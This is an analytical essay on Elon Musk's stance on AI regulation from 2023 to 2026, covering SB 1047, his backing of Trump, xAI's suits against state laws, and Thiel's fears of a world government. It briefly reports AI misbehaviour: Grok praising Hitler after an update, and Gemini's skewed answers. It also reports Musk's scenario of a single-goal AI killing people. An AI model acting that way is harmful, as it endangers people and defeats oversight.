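In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk did not sign it, as Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'* noted at the time, and his name is not among the leading signatories listed with the statement. The signatories included Altman, Hinton, Bill Gates and two cofounders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

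Musk's absence is weak evidence about his beliefs, since he had warned of civilizational destruction on national television only weeks before. He may not have wanted to appear beside Altman, or he may not have got around to signing. Altman signed the statement, which committed him to nothing, but not the letter, which would have stopped his company's next model. Musk signed only the letter, though neither text would have burdened his own company.

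Hinton and Gates signed even though both had criticized the pause, which also shows that agreement about the danger settled little about policy. Someone can believe that AI might cause human extinction and still oppose a specific restriction without being a hypocrite, and that has to apply to Musk in later years too.

### From an agency to a referee

Musk kept calling for regulation while he built the company. Newsio (2023) reported that in the Carlson interview he described an agency that would first seek insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules. He hoped that the major developers would "grudgingly" accept them, according to PYMNTS. He gave more emphasis to consulting industry than in his 2017 proposal, and less to the power to make everyone slow down. In the same interview he said that government agencies' degree of access to Twitter had astonished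 him. He still wanted a new agency for AI, so distrust of regulators is a difficult way to explain his position in 2023.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives to a closed forum on September 13. Reporters could not attend, so the public accounts of what Musk told the senators come from what he and others said as they left. Musk told reporters that AI needed a "referee", as sports do, to make sure that companies acted safely and in the public interest. He thought the chance of AI killing everyone was low but above zero, and argued that the government should therefore act in advance.

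He was more specific at the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, where he proposed an independent referee that could observe the leading AI companies and sound the alarm if it had concerns. He admitted he did not know what fair rules would look like and said insight had to come before oversight. In a public conversation with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the end of the summit, he acknowledged that developers would find regulation annoying but said experience had shown that having a referee was valuable.

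Musk's proposal for a referee was much less restrictive than licensing, which Altman had proposed to the Senate that May. Under licensing, a developer must apply to an agency, which judges the application against a standard, and get its approval before training or releasing a powerful model. Musk would let developers proceed by default, with a referee who watches and intervenes only if something looks dangerous.

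An advantage of observing first is that a referee could start work without a safety standard and help to develop one. A licensing agency needs a standard from its first day, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable test for whether a model might escape human control. The disadvantage is that the alarm may come too late, which was Musk's own objection in 2017 to agencies that governments set up after a disaster. An alarm is also useful only if somebody has the power to act on it, and Musk did not say who that would be. The sporting comparison obscures this gap, because sports referees enforce existing rules and can stop play.

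The request was oddly modest given how dangerous Musk considered AI. Olson, in *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening*, quotes him in 2023 calling it "a bigger risk to society than cars or planes or medicine". American regulators must approve a new airliner or drug before a company can sell it, so he was asking for less control over AI than over products he thought less dangerous. He was also asking for less than he had in the pause letter he signed in March, and xAI was days away from releasing Grok. He may have softened his position for strategic reasons as his own company approached the frontier. But he had put insight before oversight since 2017, so he may only have been describing the first stage of the same plan.

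Two days before the summit opened, Biden had signed his AI order, which required developers to provide some of the insight Musk was asking for.

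## 2024: backing both SB 1047 and Donald Trump

Biden had created his rules for frontier AI by executive order, so his successor could cancel them with a signature. Trump had promised to do so, and supporters of SB 1047 wanted a state law in place in case he won. *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) quotes Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, as saying, "Any executive order can be changed by any president." By the end of August 2024, Musk was supporting both the bill and Trump.

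### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models." Until 2027, these were models trained using both more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill also covered new versions of such a model if someone fine-tuned it (adjusted it with further training) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

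The duties all concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This provision came closest to Musk's fear of losing control of AI, though its threshold was far below extinction. Other grave harms of similar severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

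A developer of a covered model had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse before training began, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control;
- write a safety plan that included tests for critical harm, follow it, and publish a redacted copy;
- assess the model before release, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable;
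- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including the theft or escape of a model's weights;
- let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

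The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would be up to $10 million and then $30 million, in addition to any damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider, among other things, how the developer's safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

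SB 1047 let developers judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, without requiring a license or government testing first, but the state could act against them if they judged carelessly. This was fairly close to the referee Musk had proposed at Bletchley Park in 2023, with the important difference that California could impose a penalty.

### What it would have meant for xAI

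Musk acknowledged that the bill would apply to his own company, xAI, writing that its team was mostly in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). The bill's $100 million threshold was less than 2 percent of the $6 billion xAI had raised in May, and Hetzner reported that the company had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Even if xAI's existing models were too small to be covered, the company was trying to catch up with OpenAI and would almost certainly have trained a covered model soon.

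xAI would then have owed California every duty in the list above. It would have avoided one set of obligations. Operators of very large clusters had to check the identity and purpose of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but this would not have mattered while xAI used the Memphis cluster for its own training. The whistleblower rules, on the other hand, were unusually broad. They protected contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, so they would probably have covered xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, if he had reported the company to the state.

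### The bill and the campaign side by side

Trump's pledge to cancel Biden's order was well known by the time Musk endorsed him. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trump promised at an Iowa rally in December 2023 to cancel it on his first day back in office. The Republican Party platform committee approved its version of the pledge on July 8, five days before the endorsement. The platform offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in place of the order, without mentioning safety tests or reports. The campaign did not respond when reporters asked for details, according to Fortune, and TIME reported that the pledge worried some AI experts.

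| Date in 2024 | AI rules | Musk and the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| May | California's Senate passes SB 1047 | Musk launches America PAC to support Trump |
| July 8 | Republican platform committee approves the pledge to repeal Biden's AI order | |
| July 13 | | Musk endorses Trump |
| July 15 | Republican delegates adopt the platform | |
| July to September | | Musk gives America PAC about $75 million |
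| August 26 | Musk writes that California should probably pass SB 1047 | |
| August 28 and 29 | The Assembly passes the bill and the Senate approves the final version | |
| September 29 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it | |
| October 5 | | Musk joins Trump on stage in Butler |
| November 5 | | Trump wins the election |

Musk's support for Trump began before the shooting in Butler. He had started a super PAC, America PAC, in May (Fortune, 2024). In the week of the shooting, Bloomberg reported that he had given it money, although he had earlier denied donating to either candidate, according to The Daily Beast. *Elon Musk endorses Trump after shooting at campaign rally* (Ma, 2024) reported that he posted "I fully endorse President Trump" within minutes of the attack. The shooting probably influenced the timing of his endorsement more than his choice of candidate.

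Musk gave $75 million to a group backing Trump (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk dropped $75 million to elect Trump*) in the same three months in which he endorsed SB 1047. He gave the group another $43.6 million in the first half of October (Fortune, 2024). CBS News' *Elon Musk spends $277 million to back Trump and Republican candidates* put his total for the election at $277 million, more than any other donor to either party, and year-end filings raised it above $290 million, according to KRDO. Reports of his support for SB 1047 describe posts on X, his social network, and mention no spending.

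### How Musk came to support the bill

Hendrycks is the obvious link between Musk and SB 1047. He directed the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, while advising Musk's company xAI, and Quach described him as one of the bill's chief backers. The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, who responded to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Hendrycks told Semafor in June that if Trump took a very strong stance against AI safety, it might make sense not to ally with him. Musk endorsed Trump less than six weeks later.

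The blog Astral Codex Ten published the fullest account from the supporters' side. Its author favored the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its supporters. Musk's endorsement excited him more than any other, because opponents had tried to portray the bill as an attempt by overbearing Democrats to crush progress, and nobody could plausibly describe Musk that way. He gave Hendrycks much of the credit for persuading Musk, but prefaced this with "I imagine". The guess is reasonable, since the two men worked together, but the blog doesn't describe any conversation between them.

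The same post praised Hendrycks for giving up about $20 million in AI company equity after critics accused him of a conflict of interest. The author corrected this in a footnote: Hendrycks had sold a much smaller stake in Gray Swan, a safety company, and says he separately turned down $20 million in xAI equity. If so, he had little to gain financially from xAI's success. This helps explain why the bill did not spare the company, but it is not evidence of Musk's own motives.

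The endorsement probably changed few votes in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill cleared the Assembly's Appropriations Committee the week before Musk's post, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Assembly passed it two days after the post. Ghaffary (2024) gave the vote that evening as 41 to 9, and Astral Codex Ten later gave it as 49 to 15. Newsom still needed persuading. Musk was poorly placed to persuade him because he was then spending heavily to defeat Newsom's party, though his support did make it harder to dismiss the bill as a partisan project.

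### Who opposed it and what the supporters answered

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave it cautious support after legislators adopted some of its suggestions, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that parts of it still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". Fortune (2024) noted that some of the companies and AI leaders resisting the bill had previously asked for regulation. Fifteen months earlier, for example, OpenAI's Altman had proposed licensing that would have been considerably stricter than anything in the bill.

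The most contentious issue was open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and other investors objected that developers would be held responsible for changes made by strangers, and warned that companies would stop releasing open models if they might face criminal liability for someone else's misuse. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown requirement would effectively destroy open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten called this false and complained that Li had founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

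The final text mostly supports that reply, since the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control and the state's remedy was a civil suit. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have become a developer with its own duties. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent dangerous modifications, which is very hard to do after publishing a model's weights. The objection was exaggerated, but the bill would have made the largest open releases legally riskier.

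Other critics thought California was acting on too little evidence. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, an industry group, said that developers would struggle to comply because AI's harms are hard to foresee, and that companies preferred uniform federal rules. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised concerns in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee, 2024). Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes her view that narrower bills on sexual deepfakes and election advertising had "a firmer evidentiary basis". Wiener replied that Congress would probably not act.

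Some opponents also described SB 1047 as regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that three of the biggest were fighting the bill, which is good evidence that they didn't want it. Senator Scott Wiener's office had said from the start, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, that its duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models.

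Newsom (2024) gave different reasons for his veto. He said that a rule based on size and cost could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said the state might need to act alone if Congress did not act. He announced that experts would help the state develop an alternative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

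Supporters found Newsom's reasoning hard to take seriously. Legislators had limited the bill to large models because its opponents demanded protection for small companies, and Astral Codex Ten said that nobody wanted to reject it for being too lenient on small models. The blog suggested that wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway had influenced Newsom, but it offered little evidence beyond their opposition to the bill and their ties to him. Newsom's technical point still has some merit, because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, but legislators could have addressed this by adding smaller models to the bill without exempting the large ones.

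### Principle, advantage or gesture

Musk called the bill a "bitter pill" and presented his endorsement as a consistent application of his principles. The endorsement is better evidence of principle than his support for the pause letter, which would not have restricted xAI until it caught up with GPT-4. SB 1047 would have imposed enforceable duties on xAI at the same thresholds as its rivals. Supporting it also put Musk at odds with Andreessen, another prominent Trump backer. It put him on the same side as Wiener, with whom he had clashed over a law on whether schools could be required to tell parents about a child's gender identity.

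The cost to xAI would probably have been modest, however. Wiener himself called the bill "light-touch". Astral Codex Ten noted that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, roughly in line with the Nasdaq index, even though prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before. If the bill had threatened the industry, the veto should have raised the shares by more. This is a rough test, because these huge companies have many other businesses and neither OpenAI nor xAI was publicly traded. But if the bill would have done little damage to AI companies, as its supporters argued, Musk was not sacrificing very much by endorsing it.

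Musk might still have gained if SB 1047 burdened OpenAI, which he had sued twice, more than xAI. The best evidence for this theory is the bill's whistleblower rules. By protecting employees who reported safety problems, they could have embarrassed OpenAI sooner than xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that nearly half of the company's AI governance staff had left, and he had given up his own equity to avoid signing an extensive nondisclosure agreement.

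Most of the other provisions would have burdened xAI more than Google, and probably more than OpenAI. Audits, safety plans and compliance staff cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they would have taken a larger share of xAI's resources. A young company with a less developed safety program would also have done worse when a court compared its precautions with those of its peers. The strategic explanation therefore fits Musk's support for SB 1047 poorly. He may have enjoyed opposing OpenAI over the bill, but supporting it would have been an inefficient way to harm the company.

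The timing is more awkward for Musk. Wiener introduced the bill in February, and Musk endorsed it six months later, in the last week of the legislative session, after it had passed one chamber and the key committee in the other. He wrote only that California should "probably" pass it. If he wanted credit for supporting safety without much effort, a late endorsement was a good way to get it.

The delay has an innocent explanation too. Legislators were amending the bill throughout the summer, and Anthropic also waited until late August to give its qualified approval. The outcome was still undecided when Musk posted, since the Assembly had yet to vote and Newsom had another month to decide. If Newsom had signed the bill, Musk's company would have had to obey it, so Musk accepted a real risk of regulation by supporting it. Sincere belief therefore explains the post better than commercial advantage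 does, although he seems to have been willing to put only a little time and influence into acting on that belief.

### AI among his reasons for backing Trump

Musk did not give AI policy as a reason in his best-known statements of support for Trump. According to The Hill, he wrote in March 2024 that he had voted entirely for Democrats until a few years earlier, but now thought "America is toast" without a "red wave", a sweeping Republican victory. The Hill also described his criticism of diversity programs, and The Daily Beast listed his objections to Biden's immigration policies and support for unions. At the Butler rally in October, Musk called Trump the only candidate "to preserve democracy in America" (Kinnard, 2024).

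He also gave long interviews during the campaign and discussed AI in at least one of them, telling Carlson in October that he did not trust OpenAI or Altman. That was a complaint about a competitor, and he could have made it whichever candidate he supported. He may have given AI policy as a reason for backing Trump elsewhere, but it was plainly not a prominent one.

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, cited AI in explaining their support for Trump on a podcast in July 2024. Andreessen worried that onerous regulation would hold the United States back while China moved ahead. Horowitz read out the Republican platform's pledge to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and said it "sounds like a good plan to me". They backed Trump partly because he would remove Biden's rules for frontier AI models, whereas Musk backed him despite supporting similar rules in California.

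Musk's endorsement of Trump therefore suggests that he gave AI regulation little weight when he chose a president, but it does not show that he had changed his mind about it. He had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 20 percent, according to The Washington Times' report on his SB 1047 post. Someone who believed that figure would normally treat AI policy as one of the most important issues in any election, but Musk spent more than $290 million on this one without publicly making his support conditional on Trump keeping or replacing Biden's safety reports.

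He could have believed that the election would make little difference to the danger. Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, had acknowledged existential threats from AI, but in her main speech on the subject she emphasized present harms such as deepfake abuse and faulty algorithms in health care. The reporting requirements in Biden's order were also fairly light. But Harris was more likely to keep them than Trump, who had promised to cancel them on his first day.

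A California law could have made up for some of that loss, and a person who wanted Trump to win for other reasons might have supported SB 1047 as insurance. Musk does not seem to have described it that way. The bill also stated that it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, so even if Newsom had signed it, the Congress and president that Musk was spending money to elect could have preempted it.

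## Distrust of regulators as a reason to oppose AI rules

A person can think AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose rules for it, on the grounds that whoever enforces the rules may be more dangerous than the companies. If one company trains a biased or reckless model, its customers can go to a competitor, but a bad rule applies to every developer, and the agency behind it may last for decades. Governments also have police and armies, which AI companies lack.

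Members of the tech right have made three arguments against AI rules. They say that regulators would force political bias into AI, that safety rules protect the largest companies, and that effective control of AI would lead to a world government. These arguments apply to different rules, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Political bias

Musk first directed his complaint about "woke" AI at developers, and his best example came from Google in February 2024. Google's Gemini model responded to requests for historical pictures with images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and the company suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Users also circulated an answer in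 which Gemini advised against misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Musk has since cited that answer as evidence that such training could be lethal. He reasons that a system trained to put one value above everything else may, if it becomes powerful enough, kill people to serve that value. For example, it might kill everyone to ensure that nobody is misgendered. This absurd-sounding scenario has the same structure as the stock-portfolio example he gave the governors in 2017, and many AI researchers take the general problem of badly chosen goals seriously. His argument is weakest where he infers the goals of a much more capable system from a chatbot's clumsy answer.

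Even if Musk is right, his example doesn't count against regulation. Google tuned Gemini this way without any regulator telling it to, and testing before release might have caught the problem. The argument works only if regulators would demand the same kind of tuning. There was some basis for expecting that, since Biden's AI order combined rules for frontier models with provisions on equity. Axios also pointed out that the measures companies would use to stop a model from helping build nuclear weapons look a lot like what Musk and others on the right call censorship.

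Trump used both Gemini examples, without naming the model, in his July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He called diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat to reliable AI", using the language of extinction risk to complain about accuracy. The order limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can partly satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind a model. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the rules, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

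### xAI's suits against state laws

The bias argument reached the courts in April 2026, when Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over Senate Bill 24-205. The law covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that it would have to alter its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's opinions, in violation of the First Amendment. It also claimed that the law was too vague, reached business outside Colorado and denied equal protection.

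The exemption is the strongest part of xAI's case, because a state that forbids discrimination and then excuses some of it has taken a side in a political dispute. The claim about Grok's opinions is weaker, because the law dealt with decisions about individuals, and xAI said it applied to Grok because employers, mortgage brokers and others could use the chatbot in making them. Some Democrats also had doubts about the law. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) notes that Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and that he and other prominent Colorado Democrats later persuaded the legislature to delay it.

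On April 24 the federal government asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department objected that the law would require companies to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups. Trump had made a similar complaint in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, suggesting that Colorado's law might force models to produce "false results".

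Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on these claims. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), Polis signed a narrower version on May 14 that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027 it will instead require notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and a chance for human review. The suit is still open, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing either version for violations that occur up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The period for filing that request begins when the state adopts final rules, which it had not done by late October. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the replacement may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

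xAI's other two suits have less to do with political bias. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. The company called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, criticizing xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, when the Knight Institute filed a brief in favor of transparency in July (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

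The Minnesota case concerns a ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, claiming that it restricted too much lawful speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court denied an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and that the company appealed the same day. The court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is critical of Musk, also says the law had "real problems" because it was not drafted narrowly enough.

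None of these laws is a frontier rule, so xAI's suits don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. He could consistently want the state to check whether a model can help make a bioweapon but stay out of what the model says about race. The Colorado case fits that position well, but the California case doesn't, because requiring a company to publish a summary of its training data gives officials very little discretion and imposes no political viewpoint. Someone who mainly distrusted regulators should have found that requirement easier to accept than most rules. xAI objected that competitors might learn something valuable, which is an ordinary commercial concern.

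### Protection for the largest companies

Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, made the best-known version of the capture argument on October 14, 2025, in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In Paris that February, Vance had suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer.

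The economic argument is sound because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Licensing is worse for newcomers because it can keep them out altogether. Sacks had a good case against the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023.

His case is much weaker against the laws states have actually considered. SB 53, the narrower California law that Newsom signed in September 2025 with Anthropic's support, applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Few startups come near that figure or SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold, and three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047.

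Sacks could answer that many startups build on open models released by larger companies, so a law that discouraged those releases would indirectly hurt the startups. He could also say that a legislature can later lower the threshold at which the law's duties apply. Both concerns are fair, and they support protecting open releases or fixing the threshold in the statute, but they don't show that Anthropic invented the danger to get the law.

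Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that his company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and that Hoffman defended the company. Neither they nor Sacks were neutral, since companies can profit from rules that the public needs and investors can profit when there are none. Venture capitalists who enter government and keep their industry's rules light are at least as good an example of regulatory capture as a company that lobbies for safety tests.

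### Thiel and the fear of a world government

Thiel's argument is the most ambitious, and he came to it after helping to fund the people it condemns. When he began supporting Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2005, its founders hoped to build a safe superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky later lost hope that anyone could do this in time. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. Thiel therefore changed allegiance partly because Yudkowsky's goal had changed.

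Thiel has developed his view in lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian tradition expects before the end of the world. He gave paid lectures in San Francisco in the fall of 2025 and took the subject to Cambridge, Rome and Nashville in 2026. He also explained it to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview, part of which appears in The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*. Without most of the theology, his argument runs roughly as follows:

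1. Technology has given people real means of destroying themselves. Thiel mentions nuclear and biological weapons, and does not dismiss fears about AI as baseless.
2. Frightened people will give up a great deal for protection. Thiel takes the phrase "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan.
3. Restrictions in one country cannot remove the danger, because research will continue elsewhere. Anyone who is serious about safety must therefore want worldwide control.
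4. An authority that could stop dangerous research everywhere would have to monitor laboratories in every country and overrule their governments. It would in effect be a world state.
5. People can sometimes escape a tyrannical government by moving abroad, and a rival power may defeat it. Nobody could leave a world state and no rival would remain, so its tyranny might be permanent.
6. People who value freedom should therefore resist the politics of safety, even at some risk of catastrophe.

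Thiel leaves some of the middle steps implicit, but writers on existential risk have come close to stating them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would follow if a future invention let small groups destroy civilization. He concluded that protection might require strong global governance and extremely effective policing, possibly including universal surveillance. Bostrom was exploring the possibility and was aware of the dangers of such measures, but Thiel did not invent the connection between preventing extinction and a powerful world authority.

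The argument also compares two risks that could both reasonably count as existential, since a permanent world tyranny would leave almost everyone without control over humanity's future. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes Thiel posing the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon". He needs some reason to think that the tyranny is likelier or worse than the catastrophe, and he does not seem to have offered an estimate of either.

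Thiel's argument is weakest in linking actual AI rules to the world state he fears. Neither Biden's reporting rules nor California's SB 1047 came close to creating an international authority. Rival governments have also limited nuclear weapons by treaty without merging into one state, although those treaties have been imperfect and uranium is easier to track than software. Thiel could argue that each step makes the next easier, but he would have to show why voters and competing governments could not stop along the way.

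Douthat's more personal objection concerned Palantir, which Thiel cofounded and whose software the Pentagon and Immigration and Customs Enforcement use. Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who imposed order on the world might find such tools very useful. Thiel replied that there were many possible scenarios and that "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." He was describing his intentions, but Douthat had asked about the consequences. Causeur's *L'Antéchrist, c'est les autres* ("The Antichrist is other people") adds that Thiel's fortune depends on technology accelerating without restraint. His financial interest is a good reason to examine the missing steps in his argument closely, though it doesn't refute the argument.

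Thiel has partly conceded the point about concentrated power. He casts the United States as the *katechon*, a Greek word for a force that restrains the Antichrist. But he admits that a country strong enough for this role could also become the Antichrist, and calls America "the natural candidate for katechon and Antichrist". The UnPopulist presents the concession as damning. Thiel has at least noticed the problem, but he has not explained what would keep the United States from becoming the Antichrist.

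By 2026 Thiel was applying the argument to Pope Leo XIV, who had written in his first encyclical that AI "must be disarmed" and called for international regulation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, Thiel argued that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists" because Americans might listen to the pope while the Chinese would not, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in Nashville he described regulation as a step toward a "one world government" and accused the pope and Obama of exploiting AI's unpopularity. He also claimed that Leo had taken up AI to distract from the church's sexual abuse scandals. Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, replied that Leo had named AI as a priority two days after his election (*In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo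 XIV of Using AI*).

Thiel's remarks in Aspen and Nashville leave very little room for regulation. He argues that China gains if one country restrains itself, and that joint restraint by all countries leads to tyranny. He might accept a measure that avoids both outcomes, but he does not seem to have named one.

### Whether the distrust extends to allies

The arguments about bias and tyranny are both warnings about how people in power will use control over AI. Anyone who accepts them on principle should apply them to a Republican government too.

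The "woke AI" order is a mild test of this distrust because it covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Any customer may refuse a product it considers biased. But the federal government is an enormous customer, and a company that wants its business may not bother to build a separate model for everyone else. Officials also have to decide which answers are neutral, a power xAI told a court no state should have.

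When Anthropic refused to change its Pentagon contract to permit "all lawful use" of its models, Trump administration officials sought to label the company a "supply chain risk", Platformer reports. Critics of the plans for pre-release review feared that the same officials might deny approval to models they considered "woke", or use the threat of denial to extract favors. These events support the general case for distrusting governments with power over AI, but they are awkward for people who made that case against Biden and objected less when Trump's officials put pressure on a single company.

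Sacks has opposed formal regulation more consistently than he has opposed government pressure on companies. As a senior official, he publicly denounced Anthropic for its political views. Federal preemption of state laws is also hard to reconcile with a general fear of concentrated power, because someone with that fear would usually prefer fifty states making different mistakes to one federal policy that applies everywhere.

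Thiel said in Aspen that he liked having competing centers of power and did not want everything "fused in DC". He gave Anthropic as an example, although he also claimed without evidence that it would rig the 2028 elections. On the same occasion, he praised a presidency that he believes the founders designed to be "more powerful than King George III". A strong president might check a world government, but he could also concentrate in the United States the kind of power that Thiel fears a world government would have.

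In its Colorado complaint, Musk's company xAI warned that "whoever owns or aligns the dominant models" can quietly change what people regard as true. That reasonable fear applies to owners as much as to states. KUNC cites New York Times reporting that Musk has repeatedly intervened to make Grok's answers more right-wing. In July 2025, after an update encouraging politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. xAI and other companies also agreed in May 2026 to give the Trump administration early access to their models. The arrangement was voluntary, and a company that deeply distrusted officials would have had reason to decline it.

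Distrust of regulators can explain why someone opposes a particular agency or law, but it explains much less well why a person who fears extinction would propose no alternative. Liability for serious harm, compulsory insurance, whistleblower protection and tests by independent auditors all require little trust in officials. SB 1047 contained versions of most of these measures, so Musk's support for it in 2024 was compatible with wariness of government. After Trump took office, Musk could have asked his own allies for a similar law, or at least for a replacement for the safety reports required under Biden, without having to trust Democratic regulators.

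## What AI safety advocates hoped Musk would do in the administration

Some AI safety advocates had hoped Musk would ask Trump for this kind of replacement. From June 2024 until the inauguration, they saw him as the person most likely to persuade Trump that advanced AI needed federal safety rules.

### Who was hopeful

On June 5, 2024, more than five weeks before Musk endorsed Trump, Quach suggested that Musk might get Trump to worry about the dangers of AI and support federal rules. Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", and he and Musk had already discussed an advisory role. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom she interviewed, was warier about allying with Trump.

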